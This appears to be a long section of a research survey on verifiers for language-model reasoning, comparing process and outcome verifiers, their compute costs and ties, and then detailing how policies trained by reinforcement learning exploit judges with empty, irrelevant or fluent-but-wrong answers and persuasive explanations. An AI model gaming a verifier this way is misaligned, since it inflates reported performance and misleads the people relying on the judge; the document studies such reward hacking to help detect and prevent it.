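The verifiers described so far are outcome verifiers, which give one judgment of a whole solution. A process verifier judges each step, and the system combines those judgments into a score. Process verifiers can also be discriminative or generative.

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a generative process verifier, ThinkPRM, on 1,000 chains of thought that checked solutions step by step. A reasoning model wrote the chains, and they kept only those whose verdicts on the steps matched human labels. These chains used about 8,000 step labels. For comparison, the researchers trained a discriminative process verifier from the same base model on all 712,000 labels in the collection.

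ThinkPRM did better despite having about 1% of the labels. Both verifiers were trained only on mathematics, and ThinkPRM also led outside it, by 8 points on a subset of GPQA and 4.5 points on programming problems. But most of the paper's best-of-N results use a weighted vote, so they don't test how reliable ThinkPRM's highest score is.

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the advantage of generative process verifiers in mathematics did not extend to a broader set of subjects. The paper compares all four combinations of discriminative or generative and outcome or process verifiers, trained from the same base models. In mathematics, both generative verifiers beat both discriminative ones, matching the earlier pattern. On MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 subjects including law and health, the generative outcome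 verifier did best overall, the two discriminative verifiers performed about equally, and the generative process verifier came last.

Lee and colleagues attribute the failure of step-by-step scoring partly to the length of solutions. Suppose a process verifier wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently, and rejects any solution with a rejected step. It then accepts a correct 5-step solution about 90% of the time, but a correct 30-step solution only about 55% of the time. Under more general assumptions, they prove that the expected squared error in the logarithm of a process verifier's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. For outcome verifiers, the error stays below a bound that doesn't depend on length. Consistent with this, process verifiers lost considerably more accuracy on long solutions than outcome verifiers did in their measurements.

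Process verifiers also learn to treat every step after a wrong one as wrong, but models sometimes correct their mistakes. In a mathematics test set with human labels for each step, 15.3% of the solutions contained a wrong step but ended with the right answer. Process verifiers did particularly badly on these solutions and got worse with larger base models, while outcome verifiers improved. Some of these solutions may have reached the right answer by luck. Rejecting them could be correct for a user who needs a valid proof, but a benchmark that checks only final answers counts it as an error.

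To test whether outcome verifiers were judging these solutions by the final answer alone, Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions and left the final step unchanged. Performance dropped for both the generative and the discriminative outcome verifier, so neither relied on the answer alone. This is some evidence that scalar verifiers also respond to the substance of a solution, although the drop could also reflect how wrong a jumbled argument looks on the surface.

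The third part of the explanation is the training data. Lee and colleagues kept a training chain only if its verdicts matched the labels, and a step-by-step chain for a long solution has many verdicts that could fail to match. The filter removed a disproportionate share of long solutions, leaving 94,156 chains for the generative process verifier and 171,780 for the outcome verifier. The process verifier gained least over a majority vote in subjects where its training solutions differed most in length from the test solutions (a correlation of −0.63). Relaxing the filter kept more chains but barely changed the length mismatch and didn't improve accuracy, so the filter's role remains a plausible guess.

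The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Khalifa and colleagues had human labels for the steps, whereas a language model labeled the steps in Lee's 14 subjects. Khalifa and colleagues also compared ThinkPRM mainly with discriminative process verifiers and prompted judges, not with a trained generative outcome verifier, which was the strongest type in Lee's tests.

Both papers provide evidence that reasoning helps when the subject changes or training data are scarce. When Lee and colleagues trained each verifier on a single subject instead of all 14, the discriminative verifiers lost a lot of accuracy, while the generative ones lost little. On medical and legal questions from outside the training set, both generative verifiers beat both discriminative ones. Lee and colleagues call the generative outcome verifier the most robust, by which they mean robust across subjects. Most of their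 tests used only 16 candidates per question, too few to learn much about strong selection.

### What a reasoning judgment costs

Comparing verifiers on the same number of candidates ignores how much compute each one uses to judge them. On MATH, Zhang's reasoning verifier needed only five candidates, but at its usual 32 chains of thought per candidate, judging them took 160 chains. The scalar verifier read 32 solutions once each. A developer could use the compute for those 160 chains to generate more candidates instead.

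Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, made this trade-off explicit. If a system generates $S$ solutions and judges each one $V$ times, and a judgment takes $\lambda$ times as many tokens as a solution, the total cost in units of one solution is

$$C(S,V) = S(1+\lambda V)$$

when the same model does both jobs. Their fine-tuned verifier had $\lambda = 2$, so each judgment cost two forgone solutions. Judging a candidate 32 times cost 64.

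With Llama-3.1-8B in both roles on MATH, this verifier matched the accuracy of a majority vote while using a quarter as many solutions. Including the computing used for its judgments, it needed eight times as much computing as the vote to match it, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%. The vote stopped improving at about 128 solutions, and the verifier's reasoning became a better use of computing only beyond that point. The gains were larger on harder problems. On AIME 2024, the verifier nearly doubled the vote's accuracy with 256 times the computing. The stronger QwQ-32B needed four times the vote's computing to match it on AIME 2025, and gained 2.5% with 16 times as much.

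Singhi and colleagues also estimated how to divide a growing compute budget between generating solutions and judging them. The best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of judgments per solution as $C^{0.39}$, so with ten times the compute, it was best to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and judge each one about 2.5 times as often. Iyengar found that several fixed rules, including this one, fell short in at least one setting, so the exponents don't carry over reliably to other models and verifiers.

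A majority vote takes no computation beyond generating the solutions, and a scalar verifier adds little. Montgomery and colleagues compared both with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning verifier. Generating 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem took $2.0\times10^{16}$ arithmetic operations. Scoring them with the small scalar verifier took $4.1\times10^{14}$, and judging each of them once with Heimdall took $3.1\times10^{16}$. One Heimdall judgment therefore took as much computation as generating about one and a half more solutions, while one scalar score took about a fiftieth of the computation needed to generate a solution.

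Much of that difference comes from verifier size, since Heimdall has about 20 times as many parameters. Lee's experiments give a fairer indication of how much time reasoning itself adds, because the verifiers shared base models. The generative outcome verifier took 0.057 seconds per candidate, more than 100 times the 0.0005 seconds the discriminative ones took.

Montgomery and colleagues found that the scalar verifier, combined with voting, beat Heimdall at any budget below $2.2\times10^{16}$ operations. That budget is enough for about 35 solutions with scalar scores, or eight or nine that Heimdall judges twice. Above that budget, extra solutions helped less and Heimdall performed better.

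Their headline result, a 15.3% lead for the scalar method, comes from a budget of 13.8 minutes on one processor. Heimdall made much better use of each candidate, but by their timings, that budget is enough to generate and score only one or two solutions with Heimdall, compared with 16 with the scalar verifier. At 15.7 minutes, when Heimdall could judge about four solutions, the lead fell to 2.8%.

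Reasoning helps sooner when the model compares candidates side by side. Toshniwal and colleagues used one budget to generate $2N$ solutions and take a majority vote, and the other to generate $N$ solutions and run $N$ rounds of selection in which the model compared them.

| Model | $N$ | $2N$ solutions and a vote | $N$ solutions and $N$ selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 4 | 66.4% | 69.5% |
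| QwQ-32B | 16 | 68.0% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 4 | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 16 | 84.4% | 87.1% |

The two budgets contain the same number of generated texts, which only approximates equal computing.

More judging can also be pointless. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, found that verification didn't help, and sometimes did harm, when a majority vote was already nearly as accurate as the candidate pool allowed. In other cases, the verifier was more accurate when it answered the question itself without reading the candidates. Verification was worthwhile only when the vote left room for improvement, the verifier was clearly stronger than the generator, and the two came from different model families.

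Scalar scoring can use even less compute. *HSRM* (2026) describes a tiny verifier that reads the generator's stored internal activations instead of processing the solution's text again. On GSM8K, when the generator was one of the larger models tested, this verifier matched a 7-billion-parameter process verifier while using roughly 100,000 times less compute per candidate.

### Ties among the top candidates

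Ties protect a generative verifier from a few overrated answers, but they also discard information about which accepted answer is best.

Iyengar gives an exact formula for best-of-N when the system breaks ties at random. Let the possible scores be levels $b$, from lowest to highest. Let $R_b$ be the probability that an answer scores at level $b$ or below (with $R_b = 0$ below the lowest level), and let $q_b$ be the share of answers at level $b$ that are correct. Then best-of-N succeeds with probability

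$$P_N = \sum_b \big(R_b^N - R_{b-1}^N\big)\,q_b$$

The bracketed term is the probability that level $b$ is the highest in the pool. As $N$ grows, this probability approaches 1 for the top level, so the best-of-N result comes to depend only on the answers at that level.

The judge in the earlier example accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so its ceiling is 69% on a problem with a 20% solve rate. If it could also mark some accepted answers as excellent, and did so for 30% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, the ceiling would rise to 88%. If it instead gave the top mark to 8% of wrong answers, because most of the wrong answers it accepts are persuasive, the ceiling would fall to 48%. A finer scale therefore helps only if the judge's highest marks are also its most reliable.

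Language model judges often give several responses the same top score, even on a fine scale. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models as judges, with reasoning switched off, on about four responses to each of 4,000 prompts. Accept-or-reject verdicts left a tie for the top score on 77% to 78% of prompts, and scores from 0 to 100 left one on 40% to 47%. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 available scores, mostly multiples of five, and the scale distinguished responses no better than one with 7 to 12 equally used levels. The study then fine-tuned models on the selected responses and detected no reliable difference between scoring formats, so ties may matter little when selection only has to produce decent training data.

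The loss was larger in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), which used GPT-5 to choose among four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs, and its choices achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from recognising which prompts tended to get good responses, which doesn't help to choose between responses to the same prompt.

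GPT-5 could often tell the tied responses apart when it saw them together. In a separate test with two responses at a time, direct comparison raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61%. When two responses had tied on separate scoring but their reference scores differed, GPT-5 usually picked a winner, and 78.5% of those choices were right. Landesberg warns that the gain was less consistent in stricter tests with four responses. Direct comparison also introduces position bias. Gondara's judges favoured whichever response appeared in a particular position, and that position differed between models.

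Repeated judging can also break ties, because a judge's ratings vary from run to run. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), even the most consistent judges gave a rating other than their most common one about a quarter of the time. Counting the "Yes" verdicts from 32 chains of thought gives 33 possible scores instead of two, so some of the benefit of extra judgments may come from the finer scale rather than better reasoning. At the rate Singhi and colleagues measured, 32 judgments of one candidate use as much compute as generating 64 more solutions. Reading the probability of "Yes" at the end of a single chain also gives a finer score and requires only one judgment.

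## Empty and irrelevant answers that verifiers accept

In best-of-N, the wrong candidates are real attempts at the problem, but a policy in training can drift towards answers that attempt nothing if the verifier rewards them. Several reasoning verifiers and some direct-answer verifiers accept such answers, although rejecting them looks easy, especially when the verifier has the correct answer to compare with. This contradicts an assumption of both hypotheses about reasoning, that a reasoning verifier will at least reject these answers.

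### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Huang and colleagues studied verifiers for mathematics problems with known answers. Programs that compare an answer with the key by fixed rules almost never accept a wrong one, but they reject some correct answers in unexpected formats, such as an angle in degrees where the key uses radians. On average, these programs recognised only 86% of correct answers. Huang and colleagues therefore added a language model to check only the answers that the rules had rejected.

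They then used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with several versions of this two-stage verifier. When the second check was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, the policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when it trained with the rules alone. To improve the verifier, they fine-tuned the small model on about 20,000 of its own judgments, keeping only those that agreed with GPT-4o. On answers that the rules had rejected, its precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) rose from 68% to 73%, and its true-positive rate from 49% to 62%.

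During training against the improved verifier, its reward stayed close to the reward from GPT-4o, the reference evaluator, for about 450 iterations. Then the verifier's reward surged while GPT-4o's fell steeply, and benchmark accuracy collapsed because the policy had learned to submit text with no content. Even the best checkpoint from this run averaged only 55.6%. The same verifier failed after about 400 iterations on a second mathematics collection and after about 200 on general science questions. In the science run, the policy scored 35.9% on a subset of GPQA, slightly below the 36.4% it had scored before training.

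Huang and colleagues repeated the first experiment with xVerify-3B, the direct-answer verifier they class as discriminative. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. The policy's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 6.9% to 21.7% by step 550, while the best checkpoints from the other runs reached 15.3% to 20.4%.

These results don't show that accuracy itself makes a verifier fragile. The exploited verifier was more accurate than the model it came from, but xVerify-3B was more accurate than both, with 90% precision and a 78% true-positive rate on the same test.

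### Acceptance rates by type and size

Huang and colleagues tested how widespread the weakness was by pairing 471 problems with 13 kinds of irrelevant answer. Some kinds had no content, and others only asserted that the answer was correct. The table shows the share of these answers that each general-purpose or mathematics model accepted, averaged over the 13 kinds, with its highest rate for any single kind in brackets. All these models wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

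| Model family | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 6.2% (12.5%) | 3.7% (11.5%) | 2.2% (16.4%) | 2.6% (16.6%) | 1.2% (10.0%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 23.7% (77.9%) | 22.8% (61.6%) | not tested | not tested | 12.0% (37.8%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 12.3% (25.5%) | 8.6% (42.9%) | 1.6% (4.9%) | 1.8% (7.0%) | not tested |

Among the verifiers fine-tuned for the task, the one that failed in training accepted 18.8% of these answers (35.0% of the kind it accepted most often). Another 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning verifier, general-verifier, accepted 7.7% (28.5% of its worst kind). The two xVerify models accepted almost none, with rates of 0.1% (0.4%) for the 0.5-billion-parameter version and 0.4% (1.1%) for the 3-billion-parameter version.

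These results support Huang and colleagues' advice to prefer xVerify's type of verifier, but they don't show that reasoning is the problem. The general-purpose reasoning models with 14 billion parameters or more accepted only 1% to 3% of empty or irrelevant answers on average. Specialising in mathematics made Qwen2.5 about four to ten times as likely to accept irrelevant answers, without changing its output format. The figures in brackets matter more for training than the averages, because a policy needs only one kind of bad answer that the verifier accepts.

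### Does the reasoning cause the failure?

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for xVerify's advantage. One is steering, in which text in the candidate answer sways the verifier's chain of thought. The other is that training a verifier only to separate correct from incorrect answers may teach it to ignore everything else, while training it to write long explanations gives it more chances to pick up accidental associations.

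Two judgments reproduced from the failed run fit the steering explanation only loosely, because neither answer contained an argument that could have persuaded the verifier. In one, the verifier's chain of thought attributed the reference value to an answer with no content, then found the two equal. In the other, the verifier copied the irrelevant text into its chain of thought, compared nothing, and still declared the answers equivalent.

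*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test, which uses the same model with and without reasoning. The team ran it after a training run collapsed, in which the policy had learned to write content-free text of fewer than 30 tokens that the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rewarded. They gave various judges ten content-free answers to questions from five collections, along with the reference answers. When the judges had to reply with only yes or no, Qwen2.5-72B accepted an average of 66.8% of the content-free answers, Llama-3-70B 80.6% and GPT-4o 14.6%. These judges wrote no reasoning for the answers to steer, so steering can't be the only cause.

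Adding a chain of thought and a majority vote over five judgments had opposite effects on two models of the same family.

| Judge | Questions | Bare verdict | Reasoning and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | All five collections | 66.8% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | GSM8K | 87.6% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All five collections | 12.6% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 12.8% | 87.6% |

The smaller model's results are what one would expect from steering. The larger model's overall result is the opposite, mostly because reasoning cut its acceptance rate from 51.4% to 5.3% on a multi-subject collection.

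The two papers also report very different results for Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted 1.2% of irrelevant answers in Huang and colleagues' tests and 66.8% in Zhao and colleagues'. The tests used different irrelevant answers, but the difference in prompts probably matters more. Huang and colleagues told their untrained judges to reject nonsense and didn't show them the question. Zhao and colleagues showed the question, and when they removed it, the model's acceptance rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a collection of open-domain questions.

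One possible reason is that a judge that sees the question solves it and credits the candidate with the answer, much as the verifier in the failed run read the reference value into an empty answer. Stronger models would be more prone to this, which would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more content-free answers than those with 7 and 14 billion. The smallest model they tested, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on ordinary answers hardly agreed with human judgments.

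In one comparison, Huang and colleagues changed the prompt as well as fine-tuning the verifier. They gave the fine-tuned verifier the question and dropped the instruction to reject nonsense, so the rise in its acceptance rate from 12.3% to 18.8% may come partly from the new prompt rather than the fine-tuning.

The comparison with xVerify has more confounds. The exploited verifier learned from one capable 32-billion-parameter model's answers to 1,000 mathematics questions, so it probably saw few answers that made no attempt at the question. Chen and colleagues trained xVerify on 43,204 examples, with responses from 15 models of very different ability. Their annotators marked a response as incorrect if it never settled on a clear answer, or if it was irrelevant and contained the right answer only by coincidence. Such labels directly teach a verifier to disregard irrelevant text, whatever the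 verifier's output format. The 3-billion-parameter xVerify also has twice as many parameters as the exploited verifier and a different base model, Llama 3.2. And since xVerify is a language model that writes its verdict, its success is not direct evidence about scalar heads.

The training explanation has some independent support. Zhao and colleagues tested a direct-answer judge that another team had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 labelled judgments. It accepted only 1.1% of the content-free answers, while the original model accepted 12.6%, although the two had different prompts. The judge's training data did not include content-free answers, and adding them reduces acceptance further.

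Huang and colleagues also trained policies with general-verifier, a fine-tuned reasoning verifier, and found no sign of exploitation. Those policies averaged 57.0% on the first mathematics collection and 60.6% on the second, where training with the rules alone gave 58.7%. Training data and prompts therefore seem to matter at least as much as whether the verifier reasons. Isolating the effect of reasoning would require training both kinds of verifier from one base model with the same labels and prompt, which neither paper does.

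When an answer key is available, a verifier that skips the reasoning loses little accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge with and without a chain of thought. The chain of thought raised its accuracy from 96.4% to 97.0% on their main test set and lowered it from 96.2% to 95.9% on a set of unfamiliar questions. Reasoning mattered more in the cable problem, where the verifier had no answer key.

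### Surface wording and scalar scores

The nearest evidence on scalar heads concerns a milder weakness, dependence on the exact words of an answer. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared scalar verifiers with implicit reward models. An implicit reward model has no separate output for its score. It scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by how much more probable training has made that response:

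$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. Both types can start from the same language model and train on the same preferences with the same Bradley–Terry loss.

In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained scalar verifiers and implicit models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both learned to rank the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the scalar verifiers were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

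The way each score changes in training accounts for the difference. Let $h$ be the vector that the language model computes to represent a response, and suppose that training adjusts only the final layer. After one training step on a preferred response and a rejected one, the scalar score of any other response changes in proportion to

$$\langle h,\; h_{\text{preferred}} - h_{\text{rejected}}\rangle$$

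Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so raising the score of the preferred response also raises the score of a paraphrase. In an implicit model, the change in the paraphrase's score also depends on which tokens the two responses share. If they share few, raising the score of one can lower the score of the other.

On ordinary chat data, scalar heads again handled paraphrased and translated responses better, but the implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Razin and colleagues report that their main conclusions about scalar heads also hold for direct-answer verifiers scored by the probability of "Yes". Scoring by the probability of a word therefore doesn't seem to make a verifier more dependent on wording, which is some reason to expect scalar heads and direct-answer verifiers to behave alike. However, these tests can't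 show how often scalar heads accept empty answers, because a paraphrase, unlike an empty answer, keeps the original meaning.

### Which flaw a policy finds

Huang and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, their small reasoning model accepted 12.3% of irrelevant answers, but the policy trained against it never exploited this flaw. They suggested that the policy was too weak to find it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) propose and test a more precise explanation.

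If the policy writes $N$ responses per training step, a share $p$ of them are irrelevant answers of one kind, and the judge accepts a share $f$ of those, the expected number of rewarded responses per step is

$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,f$$

Lyu and colleagues predicted that the flaw with the highest exposure would be the first a policy exploited. Their policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, almost never wrote irrelevant answers unprompted (19 in 174,760 responses). To vary $p$, before reinforcement learning they fine-tuned the policy on its own correct solutions, with some replaced by irrelevant answers. They used 14 kinds of irrelevant answer, each making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and rotated these shares across three starting policies so that every kind appeared at every level.

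They then carried out 36 training runs with seven judges, recording each prediction before training began. Each run had 300 steps of 256 responses, and the judge's verdict was the only reward, with no rules applied first. They counted a flaw as exploited once accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive evaluations.

The policy exploited flaws in 12 runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest frequency in only 2. In 5 of the runs, that flaw had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest frequency. Six further runs used only two kinds of irrelevant answer, chosen so that one had higher exposure and the other had either a higher acceptance rate or a higher frequency. In all six, the policy first exploited the kind with higher exposure.

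Exposure also predicted the timing. The step $t$ at which exploitation began followed

$$\log t \approx 5.64 - 1.03\,\log(\text{exposure})$$

so doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait, from about 138 steps at an exposure of 2 to about 68 at an exposure of 4. Below about 1.9 rewarded responses per step, no flaw took hold within the 300 steps of the main runs. Exposure describes only the start of a run, however. In several runs, a flaw that the judge accepted more often later displaced the first one. Blocking the first flaw with a rule didn't protect the judge for long either. In the two runs where Lyu and colleagues tried this, the policy began exploiting another flaw only 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the original.

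No run against xVerify led to exploitation. Its 0.5-billion-parameter version accepted each kind of irrelevant answer on at most 0.4% of problems. Even if a policy wrote one kind of irrelevant answer in 4% of its responses, xVerify would reward such an answer only about once every 24 steps.

When Lyu and colleagues retested the two verifiers behind the puzzle, the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs on hard problems and the original in one. The fine-tuned verifier accepted two kinds of content-free answer at rates of 63% and 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. Both verifiers were tested with the same starting policies, so the difference in exploitation must come from what the verifiers accept. However, their prompts also differed, because Lyu and colleagues kept the original ones.

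### Why exploitation needed hard problems

The policy exploited verifier flaws only when it trained on problems that it had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. When it trained on problems that it had solved five to seven times, it did not exploit even flaws with exposures as high as 9.4.

GRPO can account for this, because it scores each response relative to the others in its group of eight. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group, the weight on each accepted response is

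$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

On hard problems, judges with these flaws accepted about 20% of responses early in training, which gives a weight of nearly 2. On easy problems they accepted more than 60%, and the weight was about 0.75. An irrelevant answer also gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses, so one accepted half the time would gain on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. The hard and easy sets came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

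### Why accuracy tests missed the flaws

Static accuracy, measured on the policy's ordinary answers, predicted exploitation worse than chance. Across the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked a flaw that the policy exploited above one that it did not 97% of the time. The figure was 94% for acceptance alone and 38% for static accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Static accuracy can miss this flaw largely because irrelevant answers are rare. If they make up 19 of 174,760 responses, a judge that accepts every one of them loses about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Lyu and colleagues measured static accuracy on 1,000 responses, a sample that would typically contain no such answer. The fine-tuned verifier scored 97.9% and the model it was tuned from scored 93.3%. This is a real difference in how well they judge ordinary attempts, but not necessarily in how they treat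 empty ones. Accuracy is also a single number for each judge, so it can't indicate which of 14 flaws a policy will find. The 38% figure doesn't show that accurate judges are generally easier to exploit, because it reflects only four judges and one of the more accurate ones happened to be vulnerable.

Checking answers with rules first makes the differences between verifier models even harder to see. In Huang and colleagues' static test on their main training dataset, the two-stage verifier's precision was 98.3% with the exploited model, 98.6% with the original version of that model and 99.2% with xVerify-3B.

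Averaging over many kinds of irrelevant answer can also hide a flaw. Lyu and colleagues audited Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, with its extended reasoning switched off. It accepted one kind of content-free answer on 84.7% of problems but almost never accepted the others, so its average acceptance rate over all 14 kinds was about 6%. Another 2026 model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted no kind on more than 1.5% of problems, so the weakness isn't universal among recent models.

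Auditing both the judge and the policy would catch such a flaw, but the evidence for exposure comes from one small policy and from flaws that Lyu and colleagues planted. Without planted flaws, their policy exploited nothing in 300 steps, whereas Huang and colleagues' policy found its flaw unaided. The scale of training may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues generated 8,192 responses per iteration, or about 3.7 million before the reward diverged, while each of Lyu and colleagues' runs generated 76,800. At the natural rate of 19 in 174,760, a batch of 8,192 would contain about one irrelevant answer. A short pilot run can therefore miss a flaw that the policy will find in full training.

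## Fluent wrong solutions that verifiers accept

A complete solution with one early mistake is harder for a verifier to reject than an empty answer, which it can reject without understanding the problem. Every step after the mistake may follow correctly from it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) gives the example of a model that had to name the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns". The model linked the song to the wrong album, *American Idiot* instead of *21st Century Breakdown*, and then gave a plausible explanation consistent with that mistake. A judge that only checks whether each sentence fits the ones before it will probably miss this kind of error.

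A language model predicts its verdict from all the text in its context, which normally includes the candidate solution. If the candidate resembles correct solutions in the training data, the model is likely to predict "correct" even if it has calculated nothing. Zhou calls the plausible wrong answers that a judge accepts the judge's "false-positive basin".

Weaker judges approve more answers when they can read the reasoning. Tu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B answers to a set of factual questions, of which only 23.2% were correct. It approved 57.8% of them without the chains of thought, and more after reading the chains. On GSM8K, nearly all the weaker judges approved more answers when they saw the chains, even in a sample balanced between right and wrong answers.

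### What an explanation does to a verdict

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the explanation by having models rate the same answer with and without supporting text. The study used 14 models that read both images and text, and 180 questions about charts, medical scans and other pictures. The models saw a proposed answer to each question but no reference answer.

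| | No explanation | Plain justification | Chain of thought | Deliberate persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 57.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% | 70.1% |
| Correct answers accepted | 76.7% | 87.4% | 88.3% | 87.4% |

Judges were swayed by a specific, coherent case for the answer they were grading. The persuasive texts, which used 41 rhetorical techniques, worked no better than an ordinary justification. Generic text that did not support the particular answer made judges slightly stricter.

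The judges' acceptance rate rose almost as much for correct answers as for wrong ones. They became more lenient, but Cai and colleagues found no clear change in how well the judges told right answers from wrong ones on average. Much of this leniency would cancel out in best-of-N, where every candidate usually comes with its reasoning. It matters more in training, where a policy can raise a wrong answer's chance of a reward by learning to attach a good explanation to it.

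Knowing the right answer only partly protected judges from persuasive explanations. On a separate set of easy questions, the judges answered 93% correctly themselves, but persuasive explanations still cut the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. On the main set, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

### Training a model to please its own judge

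Zhou used self-play to test what happens when a policy learns from such a judge. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K training problems, then scored its own answers without a reference. Zhou paired accepted and rejected answers to the same problem and used DPO to train the model to prefer the accepted ones. The main experiment ran this loop twice. Zhou used the answer key only to measure accuracy.

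On the 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. In longer runs of five rounds, measured on 128 problems, the pass rate held near 90% and accuracy still did not improve reliably.

The policy and the judge were the same model, so training might have made the judge more lenient. To test this, Zhou had the original, untrained judge score the wrong answers from before and after training. On the 128-problem subset, its false-positive rate rose from 65% on the earlier answers to 89% on the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing to that judge. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average than before, with a clean structure and faulty arithmetic.

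A control run used the same algorithm and data but rewarded answers that exactly matched the answer key. The gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and accuracy rose by about three points. The inflation therefore came from the judge's rewards rather than from DPO itself.

The new errors also misled judges that had played no part in training. The table gives results from one of the three runs.

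| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Correct answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the original judge) | 65% → 91% | 96% → 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 95% → 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 95% → 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 97% → 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 75% → 65% |

The errors transferred least to Llama, whose false-positive rate rose by nine points. Llama also became worse at recognising correct answers, which accounts for about half of its lost ability to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Requiring approval from three judges of different families still let through 55% of the wrong answers. Judges accept some of the same wrong answers even before any training. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were each accepted by at least six of eight judges.

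Telling the judge to recompute the answer and to reject when uncertain helped only a little. On the 128-problem subset, it lowered the post-training false-positive rate from 89% to 71.9%. The judge still accepted wrong answers that it had the ability to catch. The same model solved 93% of the test problems on its own, and it rejected nearly all the wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first.

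### How large the gap can become

Let $\text{EM}$ (exact match) be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, $\text{FPR}$ the judge's false-positive rate, and $\text{FNR}$ its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge passes a fraction $1-\text{FNR}$ of the correct answers and a fraction $\text{FPR}$ of the wrong ones, so its pass rate $p$ is

$$p = \text{EM}\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\text{EM})\,\text{FPR}$$

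Subtracting the true accuracy gives the gap:

$$p - \text{EM} = (1-\text{EM})\,\text{FPR} - \text{EM}\cdot\text{FNR}$$

The first term counts wrong answers that pass, and the second counts correct answers that fail. Since $\text{FPR}$ is at most 1 and $\text{FNR}$ at least 0, the gap is at most $1-\text{EM}$.

Before self-play, Qwen3-4B had $\text{EM}=0.209$, $\text{FPR}=0.651$ and $\text{FNR}=0.036$. These rates give a gap between the pass rate and EM of $0.791\times0.651 - 0.209\times0.036 = 0.507$, which matches the measured gap of $0.716 - 0.209$. After self-play, the average gap was 0.735, or 93% of the maximum of 0.791, which implies a false-positive rate of about 0.93. Zhou's table lists 0.906 because it reports a single run.

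| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, brief answers | 20.9% | 0.791 | 0.735 | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, brief answers | 32.0% | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM-Plus, full reasoning | 83.6% | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

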